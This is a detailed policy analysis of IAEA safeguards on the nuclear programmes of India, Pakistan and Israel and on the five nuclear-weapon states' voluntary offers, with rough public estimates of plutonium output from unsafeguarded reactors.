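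The operative text offers little support for a broad reading of the phrase, which would let India withdraw a reactor from safeguards and run it on domestic uranium. Under paragraph 32 of *Full Text of the India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008), released by India's foreign ministry, safeguards on a listed plant end after India and the Agency "have jointly determined" that it can no longer be used for relevant nuclear work. Under paragraph 109, the agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item or both parties agree to terminate it. The Agency's 1973 guidance left it unclear how safeguards on a home-built reactor end. On paper, India's agreement settles that question, and India cannot end them alone.

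Indian governments have publicly left open whether India could withdraw reactors from safeguards. In December 2018, a member of parliament asked how India might leave international safeguards "in the national interest". The Department of Atomic Energy replied in *Nuclear Facilities under IAEA Safeguards* (2018) that the agreement "has adequate provisions for termination". It did not name them, and the only provision for a whole plant requires a joint decision by India and the IAEA. A preamble can guide how lawyers interpret a treaty, but it would be a weak basis for overriding an explicit clause. If India withdrew a working reactor anyway, the IAEA Board could find it in non-compliance and its suppliers could stop selling to it. That threat would probably restrain India more than the agreement's wording does, but it would be weakest if fuel supplies had already stopped, which is the case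 the preamble describes.

### Plants that come under safeguards for a while

India has not listed its reprocessing plants for safeguards, but some fuel from listed reactors will pass through them. Under a 1998 supplement to the original deal, India may keep and reprocess the spent fuel from the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, but is to reserve the plutonium for civilian use.

As under the 1968 rulebook, a reprocessing plant that is not on India's list is under safeguards only while it holds listed material. The fuel may move only after the Agency confirms that its arrangements are ready, and inspectors then come as often as the deliveries justify. Once the material has gone, the operators can use the same equipment to separate plutonium for weapons without an inspector present. *Critical Analysis of India's Safeguards Agreement INFCIRC/754*, an article from a defence institute in New Delhi,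 defends the agreement by arguing that its negotiators meant to leave India no flexibility to use safeguarded items for unsafeguarded work. That fairly describes the rules for listed fuel and plutonium, but the reprocessing plant is not listed.

Like the rulebook, the agreement has no working procedures for enrichment plants. If India offers one for safeguards, it and the Agency must first agree on procedures.

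### A protocol with one new duty

India's Additional Protocol entered into force on 25 July 2014 (IAEA, *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force*, 2014). Its content is very different from the model Additional Protocol, which the Agency devised after Iraq to strengthen safeguards. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, counted about 30 reporting duties in the model text. Its *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014) found that India seemed to have accepted only one new duty, which is to report exports to non-nuclear-weapon states of more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium a year.

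The Protocol also makes inspectors' work easier at plants already under safeguards. According to the press report *India more open to n-inspections*, on India Environment Portal, inspectors get multiple-entry visas, and India guarantees free communication of data from their surveillance and measuring devices. The Protocol gives inspectors no right to search for undeclared material. India has openly declared that much of its programme lies outside safeguards, so inspectors have less hidden activity to find, but they are not allowed to inspect much of the programme.

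In a 2009 cable, which WikiLeaks published and the Panel quotes, the US ambassador to the IAEA described India's draft protocol as weaker than even those of Russia and China, the weakest among the nuclear-weapon states. The ambassador reported that IAEA officials thought the draft set a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil.

### What remains outside

In December 2025 India had 24 power reactors in commercial operation, with a total capacity of 8,780 MWe, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Nuclear Power Plants and Projects in the Country* (2025). Sixteen are on the list of safeguarded facilities. The other eight are heavy-water reactors with a combined capacity of 2,400 MWe, or 27 per cent of the total: four at Kaiga on the south-west coast, two at Madras, and Tarapur 3 and 4. Their share has fallen from 35 per cent in 2017 because India built new civilian reactors, and all eight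 remain outside safeguards.

Dhruva, a research reactor near Mumbai that produces plutonium for weapons, is also outside the list. Cirus, another research reactor, produced plutonium for weapons until India closed it in 2010. In a 2006 interview that the Panel quotes, a journalist asked Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, whether the two research reactors were enough for the country's strategic needs or it also needed its civilian reactors. He replied that it needed more, "Not from civilian reactors, but from power reactors."

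The fast breeder programme at Kalpakkam is also outside safeguards. A breeder burns plutonium in its core and makes new plutonium in a surrounding blanket of uranium. The blanket plutonium can be weapon-grade (more than about 93 per cent plutonium-239) even when the core fuel is not. The Panel estimated in 2014 that the 500 MWe prototype could make up to 140 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, or more than 17 significant quantities. Construction began in October 2004, and the World Nuclear Association still lists the reactor as under construction.

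India also keeps its enrichment plants and everything connected with submarine reactors outside safeguards. Public estimates from the early 2020s put its stocks at roughly 0.7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, or nearly ninety significant quantities, and around five tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Analysts think the uranium is mostly for submarines. The stock figures are rough because analysts infer them from the plants' capacity and guesses about how long the plants ran.

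The SHANTI Act of December 2025, which replaced the atomic energy law of 1962, changed who may own a reactor but not how India decides which facilities to list for IAEA safeguards. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Safeguards under SHANTI Act* (2026) explains that private firms may now build, own and run power plants and make fuel, while the central government keeps exclusive control of enrichment, heavy-water production and the management of spent fuel. The safeguards in the title are domestic controls, and the document does not mention the IAEA. A private reactor that burns imported fuel will come under IAEA safeguards through the supply contract. If one ever ran on domestic uranium and India chose not to list it, the plutonium in its spent fuel would end up under government control and outside IAEA safeguards. In March 2026 India started building two more 700 MWe heavy-water reactors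 at Kaiga, where none of the existing four is listed, and it can decide whether to list the new ones.

### How much plutonium one unlisted reactor makes

The 220 MWe heavy-water reactor is the most common type in the unlisted group. Its yearly plutonium output can be estimated with simple arithmetic and four assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat turned into electricity | 29 per cent, so 760 MW of heat | Typical of this design |
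| Running time | 85 per cent, or 310 days at full power | The World Nuclear Association describes the unlisted reactors as running close to rated capacity in 2017 |
| Burn-up, the energy drawn from each tonne of fuel | 7,000 megawatt-days | The World Nuclear Association gives this as a third of the 21,000 expected from slightly enriched fuel |
| Plutonium in each tonne of spent fuel | 3.7 kg | Typical of natural uranium at this burn-up |

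The reactor produces 760 megawatts of heat for 310 days a year, or about 236,000 megawatt-days. At 7,000 megawatt-days a tonne, it uses about 34 tonnes of uranium. The spent fuel contains about 125 kg of plutonium, or between 15 and 16 significant quantities.

The result depends most on the running time. Output falls to about 103 kg at 70 per cent and rises to 147 kg at 100 per cent. The central estimate is close to an independent figure from the Panel, which put the output of the eight unlisted reactors at about 1,250 kg a year from 2,350 MWe, or 117 kg when scaled to a reactor of this size.

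As long as the reactor runs normally, 125 kg is an upper bound on the plutonium available for weapons. The plutonium is in intensely radioactive spent fuel, and India must reprocess the fuel to extract it, losing some in the process. India has also earmarked plutonium from power reactors for its breeder reactors. The plutonium is also poorly suited to bombs. After 7,000 megawatt-days a tonne, about a quarter of it is plutonium-240, which emits neutrons that can set off the chain reaction too early. Designers can work around this, and the IAEA's significant quantity does not distinguish between grades, but a country with a supply of weapon-grade plutonium has little reason to use a lower grade. The figure measures the plutonium that the IAEA cannot account for and is only weak evidence of how many bombs India builds.

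The bound would not hold if India ran the reactor for weapons. Operators can refuel a heavy-water reactor without shutting it down, so they could remove the fuel after about 1,000 megawatt-days a tonne, before much plutonium-240 forms. The reactor would consume less of the plutonium it made and yield about 0.9 kg per tonne of uranium, or some 210 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. It would also need about 236 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 34, and the refuelling machines would have to work seven times as fast, which they may not be able to do.

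### Whether foreign fuel helps the weapons programme

The dispute over the deal centres on that extra 200 tonnes of uranium. Supporters note that India has put 12 reactors of its own design under inspection, and that the original eight alone discharge about a tonne of plutonium a year that would otherwise have been outside safeguards. Critics reply that importing fuel for those reactors frees Indian uranium for the uninspected ones. At the rate worked out above, the eight inspected reactors of 220 MWe together need about 270 tonnes a year. If imports cover that, India's mines can supply one uninspected reactor running to produce weapon-grade plutonium and still have some uranium left.

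India uses separate uranium supplies for its safeguarded and unsafeguarded reactors. The World Nuclear Association reports that load factors dropped in 2008–10 because uranium was short. By July 2017, the 14 safeguarded reactors were running at rated capacity on imported uranium, and the eight unsafeguarded ones were close to it on domestic uranium. Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022) describes the same split and reports that India imported about 4,560 tonnes from Kazakhstan alone over three years. Some of that has presumably gone into the reserve India wanted.

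Running the reactors more also produces more plutonium. Across the eight unlisted reactors, every ten percentage points of running time uses about 43 tonnes of uranium and leaves about 160 kg of plutonium in the spent fuel, or 20 significant quantities. So the deal very likely increased the amount of plutonium outside safeguards, although most of it is the grade that power reactors normally produce.

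It is much less certain that this led to more bombs. Dhruva can produce 100 MW of heat, so at 70 per cent running time it needs about 26 tonnes of uranium a year and makes roughly 23 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. A single 220 MWe power reactor uses more fuel than that. A government that put weapons first could have kept Dhruva supplied through the worst of the shortage by giving up some electricity. Imports made that sacrifice unnecessary, but they would have raised weapons output only if uranium supply limited it, and reactor and reprocessing capacity may have mattered more.

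Nobody outside India can tell from public data whether the eight reactors outside safeguards are making weapons-grade plutonium. Doing so would mean burning the fuel for a seventh of the usual time, but a reactor run this way generates just as much electricity, so the power statistics would look the same. Fuel bundles would go in and out faster, but there are no IAEA inspectors at these reactors to count them.

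Comparing the deal with no deal at all also makes the critics' case look slightly stronger than it is. Without imports, the original eight listed reactors would have burned whatever domestic uranium India could spare, and all their plutonium would have been outside safeguards. The objection is stronger against the terms the Suppliers Group accepted. India badly wanted foreign fuel, and the Group could have asked it to stop making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, as all five nuclear-weapon states are believed to have done. The Group asked only that India keep working towards a treaty banning such production. No such treaty exists, and formal negotiations on its text have never begun.

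## Pakistan and Israel: safeguards on supplied facilities only

India put reactors of its own design under inspection, but Pakistan and Israel have accepted safeguards on almost nothing except what foreign governments or the Agency supplied on that condition. Inspectors do not see the plants that Pakistan and Israel built themselves, or the reactor that Israel bought without a safeguards condition.

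### Pakistan's safeguarded reactors

The IAEA legal office's register entry for Pakistan, *Pakistan, Islamic Republic of*, lists ten safeguards agreements, the first from 1962 and the last from 2017. Five name China as the supplier. Pakistan signs a new agreement for nearly every purchase, whereas India has one umbrella agreement and adds plants to it by letter.

| Reactor | Supplier | Output | Safeguards agreement | Status in 2026 |
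|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARR-1, research reactor near Islamabad | United States | 10 MW of heat | 1962 | Running |
| Karachi 1 | Canada | 137 MWe when new | 1969 | Closed in 2021 |
| PARR-2, research reactor near Islamabad | China | About 30 kW of heat | 1991 | Running |
| Chashma 1 | China | About 330 MWe | 1993 | Running |
| Chashma 2 | China | About 330 MWe | 2007 | Running |
| Chashma 3 and 4 | China | About 330 MWe each | 2011 | Running |
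| Karachi 2 and 3 | China | About 1,100 MWe each | 2017 | Running |
| Chashma 5 | China | 1,200 MWe | 2026 | Under construction |

The 1962 agreement is an Agency project of the kind the Statute's drafters expected to be normal. Canada, by contrast, sold the first Karachi reactor directly. Business Standard's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* (2026) reports that this reactor has closed, but the Agency's work there continues because the reactor's spent fuel is still stored at the site.

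All six of Pakistan's working power reactors are under safeguards. Their combined capacity is 3,530 MWe, according to Dawn's *IAEA okays Pakistan's application of safeguards at Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026). In India, safeguards cover 73 per cent of working power reactor capacity.

### The plants that make bomb material

The comparison makes Pakistan look better than it should, because Pakistan has never needed power reactors for its weapons. It makes weapon-grade plutonium in four heavy-water reactors at Khushab in Punjab, the first of which started in the late 1990s. It enriches uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and at Gadwal. It separates plutonium at a laboratory complex near Rawalpindi and probably also at Chashma, a few kilometres from the inspected power reactors. None of these plants is under safeguards, and Pakistan has no duty to declare them.

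Outside analysts estimate that the Khushab reactors each produce around 50 MW of heat, half as much as India's Dhruva. Under the assumptions used for Dhruva, each reactor would make about 11.5 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, and all four would make 46 kg, or nearly six significant quantities. Pakistan had roughly half a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium and between four and five tonnes of highly enriched uranium, according to public estimates from the early 2020s.

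Pakistan's safeguarded power reactors make perhaps 700 kg of plutonium a year, more than nine-tenths of the country's annual production. The rest, which is not under safeguards, is made for bombs.

In 1976 Pakistan accepted safeguards on a reprocessing plant that France had agreed to build at Chashma. France stopped deliveries two years later, under American pressure. Analysts who study satellite images believe that Pakistan later finished a reprocessing plant there on its own, outside safeguards. Cancelling the sale delayed Pakistan by many years, but it also removed the supplier whose conditions would have put inspectors in the plant from its first day.

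### China's claim that its sales are exempt

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Pakistan has neither the comprehensive safeguards that the Group requires of buyers nor a waiver like India's, yet China has sold it five large reactors since joining.

China relies on an exemption in the Group's guidelines for agreements a member made before joining. Chashma 2 qualifies because China and Pakistan had settled that sale by 2004 and China told the other members about it. When plans for Chashma 3 and 4 became public around 2010, China argued that an older cooperation agreement with Pakistan, usually dated to 2003, covered them too. The United States replied that new reactors needed a consensus exemption from the Group, as trade with India had, but China did not ask for one.

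Neither side can prove its case from public documents, because China has not published the older agreement and the Group has not published what China declared in 2004. The exemption covers "agreements" as well as contracts, which gives China's claim some support. But if an open-ended promise of cooperation were enough, any government could sign one just before joining and be exempt from the rule indefinitely. By most accounts from other members, China's 2004 declaration mentioned no reactors after Chashma 2, which is strong evidence against its claim.

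The claim is weakest for Chashma 5. China National Nuclear Corporation and Pakistan's atomic energy commission signed a cooperation agreement for the reactor in November 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement reached for Chashma unit 5*. The $4.8 billion deal followed in June 2023, 19 years after China joined the Group. China also has a commercial motive. Karachi 2 and 3 were the first exports of its Hualong One design, and Chashma 5 will be the third reactor of that type in Pakistan, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026).

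The other members could do little about it. The Group works by consensus, so China can block any finding against itself. The IAEA's Board does not enforce the Group's rules. When the Board approved safeguards for Chashma 3 and 4 in 2011, an Agency official called it "only a technical agreement", and Eco-Business' *IAEA nod to China, Pak pact for two new nuclear reactors* reported that the sale would still need the Group's approval. All 35 Board members, including India, supported the decision. Even a government that objects to the sale has good reason to vote for inspections.

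The Board approved the Chashma 5 agreement on 4 March 2026, again unanimously. Iran's state broadcaster reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, and the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission have since signed it in Vienna. The report doesn't include the date it took effect, but all ten earlier agreements in the register took effect the day they were signed, so this one very probably did too. Builders had put the inner dome on the containment building by November 2026. Pakistan's government expects the reactor to start by 2030, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*, though the Iranian broadcaster gives 2028.

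Safeguards on a power reactor start to matter when fuel arrives, so an agreement signed halfway through construction is not late. But it means the Board considers the sale long after the buyer and seller have committed to it.

### Karachi, 1981

The Agency had its greatest difficulty in Pakistan with the first Karachi reactor. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation and stopped sending fuel in 1976, after Pakistan refused wider safeguards. Pakistani engineers learned to make the fuel themselves in a plant outside safeguards, and by about 1980 they were loading it into the reactor.

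Operators of most power reactors shut them down and open the vessel every year or so to change the fuel. Inspectors can then count the assemblies and seal the vessel until the next refuelling. The Karachi reactor, like India's heavy-water reactors, was refuelled while it ran. Its core held more than two thousand short bundles, and all year round machines pushed fresh ones into one end of a channel and spent ones out of the other. As long as Canada supplied the fuel, the Agency knew how many bundles had entered the country. Once Pakistan made its own, an operator could in principle have run undeclared bundles through the reactor and removed them between inspections. At the rate used for India's reactors, 2.2 tonnes of normally irradiated fuel contain one significant quantity of plutonium.

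US Embassy Austria's *IAEA Safeguards in Pakistan* (1978), a declassified cable, records that David Fischer, a senior IAEA official, passed on "troubling bits of information" about Pakistan that November. In September 1981 the Director General, Sigvard Eklund, told the Board that at a few reactors refuelled during operation the Agency could not provide the required assurance until it had put certain technical measures in place. He repeated this to the UN General Assembly in November (*50th Plenary Meeting*, 1981) and stressed that he was reporting neither diversion nor non-compliance. He named no country, but governments and the press understood that the Karachi reactor was one of them.

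Eklund's wording was careful and accurate. The Agency had found nothing missing, but it might not have detected a loss with the equipment it had.

The IAEA's legal position at the reactor was fairly strong. The agreement covered the whole plant, so Pakistani fuel came under safeguards as soon as it went in. The Agency could review the design and demand operating records and regular reports. Inspectors could also come at any time, since a reactor of this size could make about 70 kg of plutonium a year and the rulebook sets no limit on visits above 60 effective kilograms. But to tell whether Pakistan was cheating, the Agency needed more cameras and a device to count the fuel bundles as they left the core. According to the IAEA's 1989 study, procedures made possible by new technology may be added "as may be agreed upon between the Agency and the safeguarded State", so the Agency needed Pakistan's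 consent to add this equipment.

The Agency had no rights outside the reactor's fence. It could not visit the fuel plant or ask how many bundles the plant had produced, which would have been the obvious way to check the reactor's records under a comprehensive agreement. It also could not look for a reprocessing plant where diverted fuel might go, although Pakistan was building one near Rawalpindi.

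Eklund's leverage was that his public refusal to vouch for Pakistan's only power reactor threatened its ability to keep buying nuclear goods abroad. Pakistan resisted at first but then accepted the extra equipment, and by 1983 the Agency was again prepared to give its assurance. The episode ended reasonably well for safeguards at Karachi, but it did not affect Kahuta, where Pakistan was already enriching uranium for a bomb.

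### Israel: one small reactor inside, Dimona outside

Israel's safeguards grew out of its 1955 cooperation agreement with the United States, which supplied a 5 MW research reactor at Soreq, south of Tel Aviv, with fuel enriched to 93 per cent. The IAEA took over the American checks in 1966 and continued them from April 1975 under a second agreement, which the parties added to in April 1977. In 1989 the IAEA reported that safeguards in Israel applied only to the Soreq reactor and a quantity of American heavy water.

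The remedies in the 1966 agreement suited a supplier's interests more than an inspector's. If Israel broke the agreement and did not fix the breach within a reasonable time, the IAEA could be "relieved of its responsibility" to apply safeguards for as long as it could not do so effectively. If the Agency was unable to safeguard an item, the item came off the list of safeguarded items and the United States regained its right to inspect it. The Agency could publish only a summary of the list unless the government concerned agreed to more.

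The same study names the other Israeli facilities: laboratories for handling radioactive material and producing isotopes at Soreq and at the Negev Nuclear Research Centre near Dimona, a pilot plant there for extracting uranium from phosphates, and a 26 MW heavy-water reactor. Most experts believe this reactor made the plutonium for Israel's weapons. France supplied it under a secret deal in 1957, the year the IAEA was founded, and did not insist on international inspection. The reactor involved no American goods that would have put it on the list, and Israel never submitted it to safeguards.

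American scientists visited Dimona roughly once a year during the 1960s, under a private understanding between the American and Israeli governments that ended in 1969. The Israelis chose what to show them, and the visitors never saw the underground reprocessing plant that Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, described to a British newspaper in 1986.

Nobody outside Israel has verified even the reactor's power. At 26 MW, on the assumptions used for Dhruva, it would make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, or about 360 kg in sixty years. Public estimates that Israel has 0.8 to 0.9 tonnes therefore assume that it raised the power well above the IAEA's listed figure, which an inspector with access to the reactor could quickly check.

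### Twenty tonnes of Norwegian heavy water

The Dimona reactor also needed heavy water, and Norway sold Israel 20 tonnes of it in 1959. In an exchange of letters, Israel promised to use the water only for peaceful purposes and gave Norway the right to inspect it. The IAEA could not have carried out the inspections, because it had no safeguards rules until 1961.

Norway used its right to inspect the water only once, in 1961, when the water was still in drums and the reactor was unfinished. It then took no further action for about 25 years. In the mid-1980s Gary Milhollin, an American law professor, drew attention to the sale, and in 1987 Norway asked Israel to let the IAEA check the water. Israel refused, but after long negotiations it agreed in 1990 to sell back what it said was left, about 10.5 tonnes. It said the rest had been lost in use.

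That would be a loss of about 1.8 per cent a year since the reactor started in 1963, which is high but possible for an old reactor. Norway had no records to check it against. The money and the remaining water changed hands, and the matter was closed.

The bilateral promise failed even though Norway had the right to inspect and heavy water was easy to define. Norway had few inspectors, knew little about the site and risked offending a friendly government. A lapse involving heavy water also has unusually large consequences, because a reactor does not use the water up. If the Norwegian water was in the reactor from the start, as Milhollin concluded, it helped to make at least 160 kg of plutonium before 1990, or twenty significant quantities, and returning half the water did not reduce that amount.

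Agency safeguards would have caught much of this if Norway had required them and later practice had applied. Once heavy water is on the Agency's list of safeguarded items, so is any plutonium a state makes with it, and inspectors follow that plutonium into whichever plant holds it. One listed shipment would have opened Dimona to inspectors for as long as the water stayed there. Israel could have closed the reactor to them again by running it on heavy water from somewhere else. The American heavy water shows the limits of this method. It was on the list, so inspectors knew where those tonnes were, but that gave them no reason to ask what else Israel had.

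### Resolutions without inspectors

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a research reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. Eklund said the bombing of a member's plant by a state outside the NPT was a blow to the treaty and, by extension, to the safeguards system. (The Israeli and American strikes on Iranian plants in 2025 revived the complaint.) On 19 June the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted resolution 487, which condemned the attack and called on Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities" under IAEA safeguards. The resolution set no deadline or penalty, and Israel did not comply.

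The IAEA went a little further. Its Board recommended that the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, consider suspending Israel's membership rights. According to IAEA records, Poland and other governments backed the idea that September. The Conference ended technical assistance to Israel. A year later it narrowly voted to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States walked out and stopped taking part in the Agency's work for several months. The United States was the largest contributor to the budget, so few governments wanted to try such a measure again.

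*Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) describes the later efforts, which were mostly studies and meetings. In 1991 the General Conference asked the Director General to prepare a model agreement for comprehensive safeguards across the Middle East. Workshops followed in 1993, 1997 and 1998. In 2000 the Conference asked for a forum on the experience of other regions, and the Agency held it in 2011, after eleven years of disagreement about the agenda. By September 2025 the Director General was still looking for the common ground needed to write the model agreement.

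Arab governments also put forward a resolution on "Israeli nuclear capabilities", which called on Israel to join the NPT and accept comprehensive safeguards.

| Year | For | Against | Abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 49 | 45 | 16 | Adopted |
| 2010 | 46 | 51 | 23 | Rejected |
| 2013 | 43 | 51 | 32 | Rejected |
| 2014 | 45 | 58 | 27 | Rejected |
| 2015 | 43 | 61 | 33 | Rejected |

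Support barely moved in six years, while opposition grew from 45 votes to 61. The United States and its allies campaigned against the text, arguing that it singled out one country and would spoil talks on a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The one resolution that passed had no practical effect. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, took its request to Israel in August 2010, and the government turned it down. After 2015 the Arab states kept the subject on the agenda but stopped forcing votes they expected to lose.

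They moved their effort to the UN General Assembly in New York, which decided in December 2018, by 88 votes to 4 with 75 abstentions, to convene a yearly conference on a Middle East zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Israel and the United States voted against the decision and have not attended any session, including the sixth on 17–21 November 2025. The IAEA attends as an observer and has briefed delegates on existing zones, whose members accept safeguards equivalent to those the NPT requires.

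Israel is the only country in the region outside the NPT, so every other participant in the conference already has a duty to accept comprehensive safeguards. A zone treaty could tighten the rules for them, but without Israel's signature it would do nothing about the issue that led the Arab states to ask for the conference.

### The reasons they give

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, saying only that it will not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East. Its officials therefore cannot defend staying outside the NPT by citing the value of an arsenal. They argue instead that the treaty has worked badly in their region, where Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all pursued secret nuclear work while they were members. They add that a weapons-free zone can only come after peace and mutual recognition, since some of its would-be members do not accept that Israel should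 exist. The violations are real, but they justify stricter inspections at least as well as they justify having none at Dimona. The argument about peace is harder to answer, although it requires something that none of Israel's neighbours can achieve alone.

Pakistan has stayed out of the NPT because of India. In the 1970s and 1980s, Pakistani governments repeatedly offered to join the treaty, or to accept inspection of all their plants, if India did the same at the same time. India declined because it objected to the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and all others, and because it was also arming against China, which the treaty allows to keep its weapons. Pakistan risked little by making these offers as long as India was sure to refuse them. After both countries tested weapons in 1998, Pakistan said it would join only as a nuclear-weapon state, which the treaty's 1967 cutoff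 rules out.

Since 2008 Pakistan has had another grievance. It asked the United States for a nuclear deal like India's and did not get one. It has also blocked negotiations on a treaty to ban producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, arguing that a ban would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks and that imported fuel lets India widen that advantage. A ban would bring inspectors to enrichment and reprocessing plants in both countries, including Kahuta, which no supplier's contract has ever covered.

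## Voluntary offers by the five nuclear-weapon states

Britain, France and China each let the IAEA into one of their enrichment plants, although no treaty obliges them to, while Pakistan lets no inspector into its plant at Kahuta. The first two voluntary offers came out of a dispute about trade rather than weapons.

### The complaint from Japan and West Germany

In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community, chiefly West Germany and Italy, objected to the draft NPT's safeguards article, which bound only states without nuclear weapons. They hoped to build nuclear industries that would compete with American and British firms, which the article would not subject to inspection. According to the history in the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, they worried that inspections might disrupt work in their plants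 and that inspectors with access to buildings and records might steal industrial secrets.

Negotiators tried to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty and failed. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson made a voluntary offer instead. He said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. Once safeguards applied under the treaty, the Agency could inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The United States had already opened some of its reactors to the Agency under an agreement reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1964).

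American officials have always rated the offer highly. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the president in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) that it had been critical to winning over Germany and Japan. He was praising his own government's policy, but West Germany and Japan also publicly stressed the offers' importance when they were made. The offers removed one serious objection. West Germany also had other concerns, above all that Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, should keep its own inspectors.

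West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976, well before any inspector arrived under the voluntary offers. The two countries had complained most about unequal burdens, and they joined on the promise of these inspections. The British agreement, the first of the five, took effect on 14 August 1978, according to *BREXATOM* (2019), a paper on Britain's departure from Euratom. The American one followed in December 1980.

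### France, the Soviet Union and China

France stayed out of the NPT until 1992, so it had no treaty partners to reassure. Its reason for offering safeguards was commercial. The government told parliament, in the French Senate's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation d'un Accord entre la France* (1980), that some exporting countries demanded safeguards from every customer as a matter of principle, including those with nuclear weapons. Australia and Canada, both big uranium exporters, had such rules, and an agreement let France import on those terms. The government added that it remained free to use any material not subject to a peaceful-use condition in its military programme. Even before the negotiations, the European Commission (1977) noted that France wanted a text with no direct or indirect repercussions for material it had not offered.

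The Soviet Union refused inspection on its own territory during the NPT talks, but agreed to some inspection in February 1985. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985) describes the change as "an act of good will". The Soviet offer covered several nuclear power stations and research reactors, much less than Johnson had promised. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and announced its own offer the following year. United Nations records show that Indonesia welcomed both moves in 1985 as a sign that the two countries had confidence in the Agency's safeguards.

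China signed its agreement in 1988, four years before it joined the NPT. The IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989) refers in its preamble to peaceful nuclear energy and the aims of the Agency's Statute, but Article 22 suggests a motive like France's. If a foreign supplier requires safeguards on material in China, the Agency will, at China's request, apply them to that material or to an equivalent amount of the same composition. If China ends the agreement but asks for these safeguards to continue, the Agency must arrange to continue them.

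### How a facility comes under inspection

The American procedure is the best documented. The government draws up a list of eligible facilities, leaving out those that it alone judges to have direct national security significance. The list had more than 200 entries when the agreement took effect in 1980. The Agency selects facilities from the list and notifies the government. The agreement sets no minimum, so the Agency may select very few or none, unless the United States owes safeguards under another agreement.

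Once the Agency has selected a plant, the operator fills in a questionnaire on its design and material flows, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *International Safeguards*. The government and the Agency negotiate a "facility attachment", which sets out how safeguards will work at that plant, and inspectors may visit during the negotiations. They normally announce their visits, and a Commission employee accompanies them where possible. The procedures must match those the Agency uses at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states, because the offer was meant to put US companies under the same burden as companies in those states.

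The Agency could not afford to inspect every eligible plant. When almost 50 governments worked out the model comprehensive agreement in 1970–71, they realised that the United States and Britain would have as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting them all would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the Agency fully inspect only plants that were advanced in design or sensitive in international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany supported this, although they had the most to gain from fuller coverage.

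Australia also wanted the remaining eligible plants to carry some of the burden by keeping records and sending reports, without routine inspections. The Agency feared that so many reports would swamp its staff, so it and the United States agreed on a second category of plants, set out in a protocol, from which the Agency may demand reports. Britain reports more. According to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, published by its nuclear regulator, ONR, Britain sends accounting reports and basic design information for every facility it offers, whether or not the Agency selects it.

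The United States can also take a selected facility off the list by notifying the Agency of the date and the amount of material inside. In "exceptional circumstances" it may skip the advance notice, according to the copy of the agreement on the Federation of American Scientists' website. It can instead withdraw material from a facility that stays on the list. If the material is going to an unlisted site, the United States must give notice first but need not say what it wants the material for. Safeguards then end on withdrawal.

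The right to withdraw material from safeguards changes what an inspection can detect. In Japan, inspectors look for any sign that the state has diverted civilian material to a bomb. In the United States, they look for material that has left a selected facility without notice, because the government can send that material to a weapons plant without violating its agreement if it notifies the Agency first.

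### The five agreements compared

In *Comparison of the Obligations Contained in Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreements* (2017), Adams, a State Department official, observes that few people understand how much the five states' obligations differ. The table sets out the main clauses. The British column uses the current text, the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), which replaced the 1978 agreement when Britain left Euratom.

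| | United States | United Kingdom | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1980 | 1978; new text 2020 | 1981 | 1985 | 1989 |
| Stated purpose | Show that safeguards bring no commercial disadvantage | Same as the United States | Encourage more states to accept safeguards | Wider NPT membership and better safeguards | Peaceful nuclear energy and the aims of the Statute |
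| What is on offer | All facilities except those with direct national security significance | All civilian material, with exclusions only for national security | Material that France designates | Peaceful facilities that Russia designates | Peaceful facilities that China designates |
| Removing a facility from the list | When the state sees fit | For national security reasons | At any time | When the state sees fit | When the state sees fit |
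| Withdrawing material | Advance notice if it goes to an unlisted site | Advance notice, for national security reasons | Advance notice | Notice | Notice |
| Additional Protocol in force since | 2009 | 2004; new text 2020 | 2004 | 2007 | 2002 |
| Access under the protocol beyond normal inspections | As in the model text, except for national security | Limited | Limited | None | None |

Britain has accepted the strictest terms on paper, because it may remove plants and material from safeguards only for national security reasons. Britain itself decides what its national security requires, which weakens the restriction. But since 1998 the British government has also promised to withdraw only small amounts of material unsuitable for explosives, and to publish the details.

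The dispute clauses show how wary Moscow and Beijing were of outside judgment. Either party to the American and British agreements can send an unresolved dispute to arbitration, and the President of the International Court of Justice can fill a missing seat on the panel. The Soviet and Chinese agreements allow arbitration only if both sides consent. All four agreements exclude the Board's findings from arbitration. The Board can report to the Security Council, as it can with any other state, but each of the five has a veto there.

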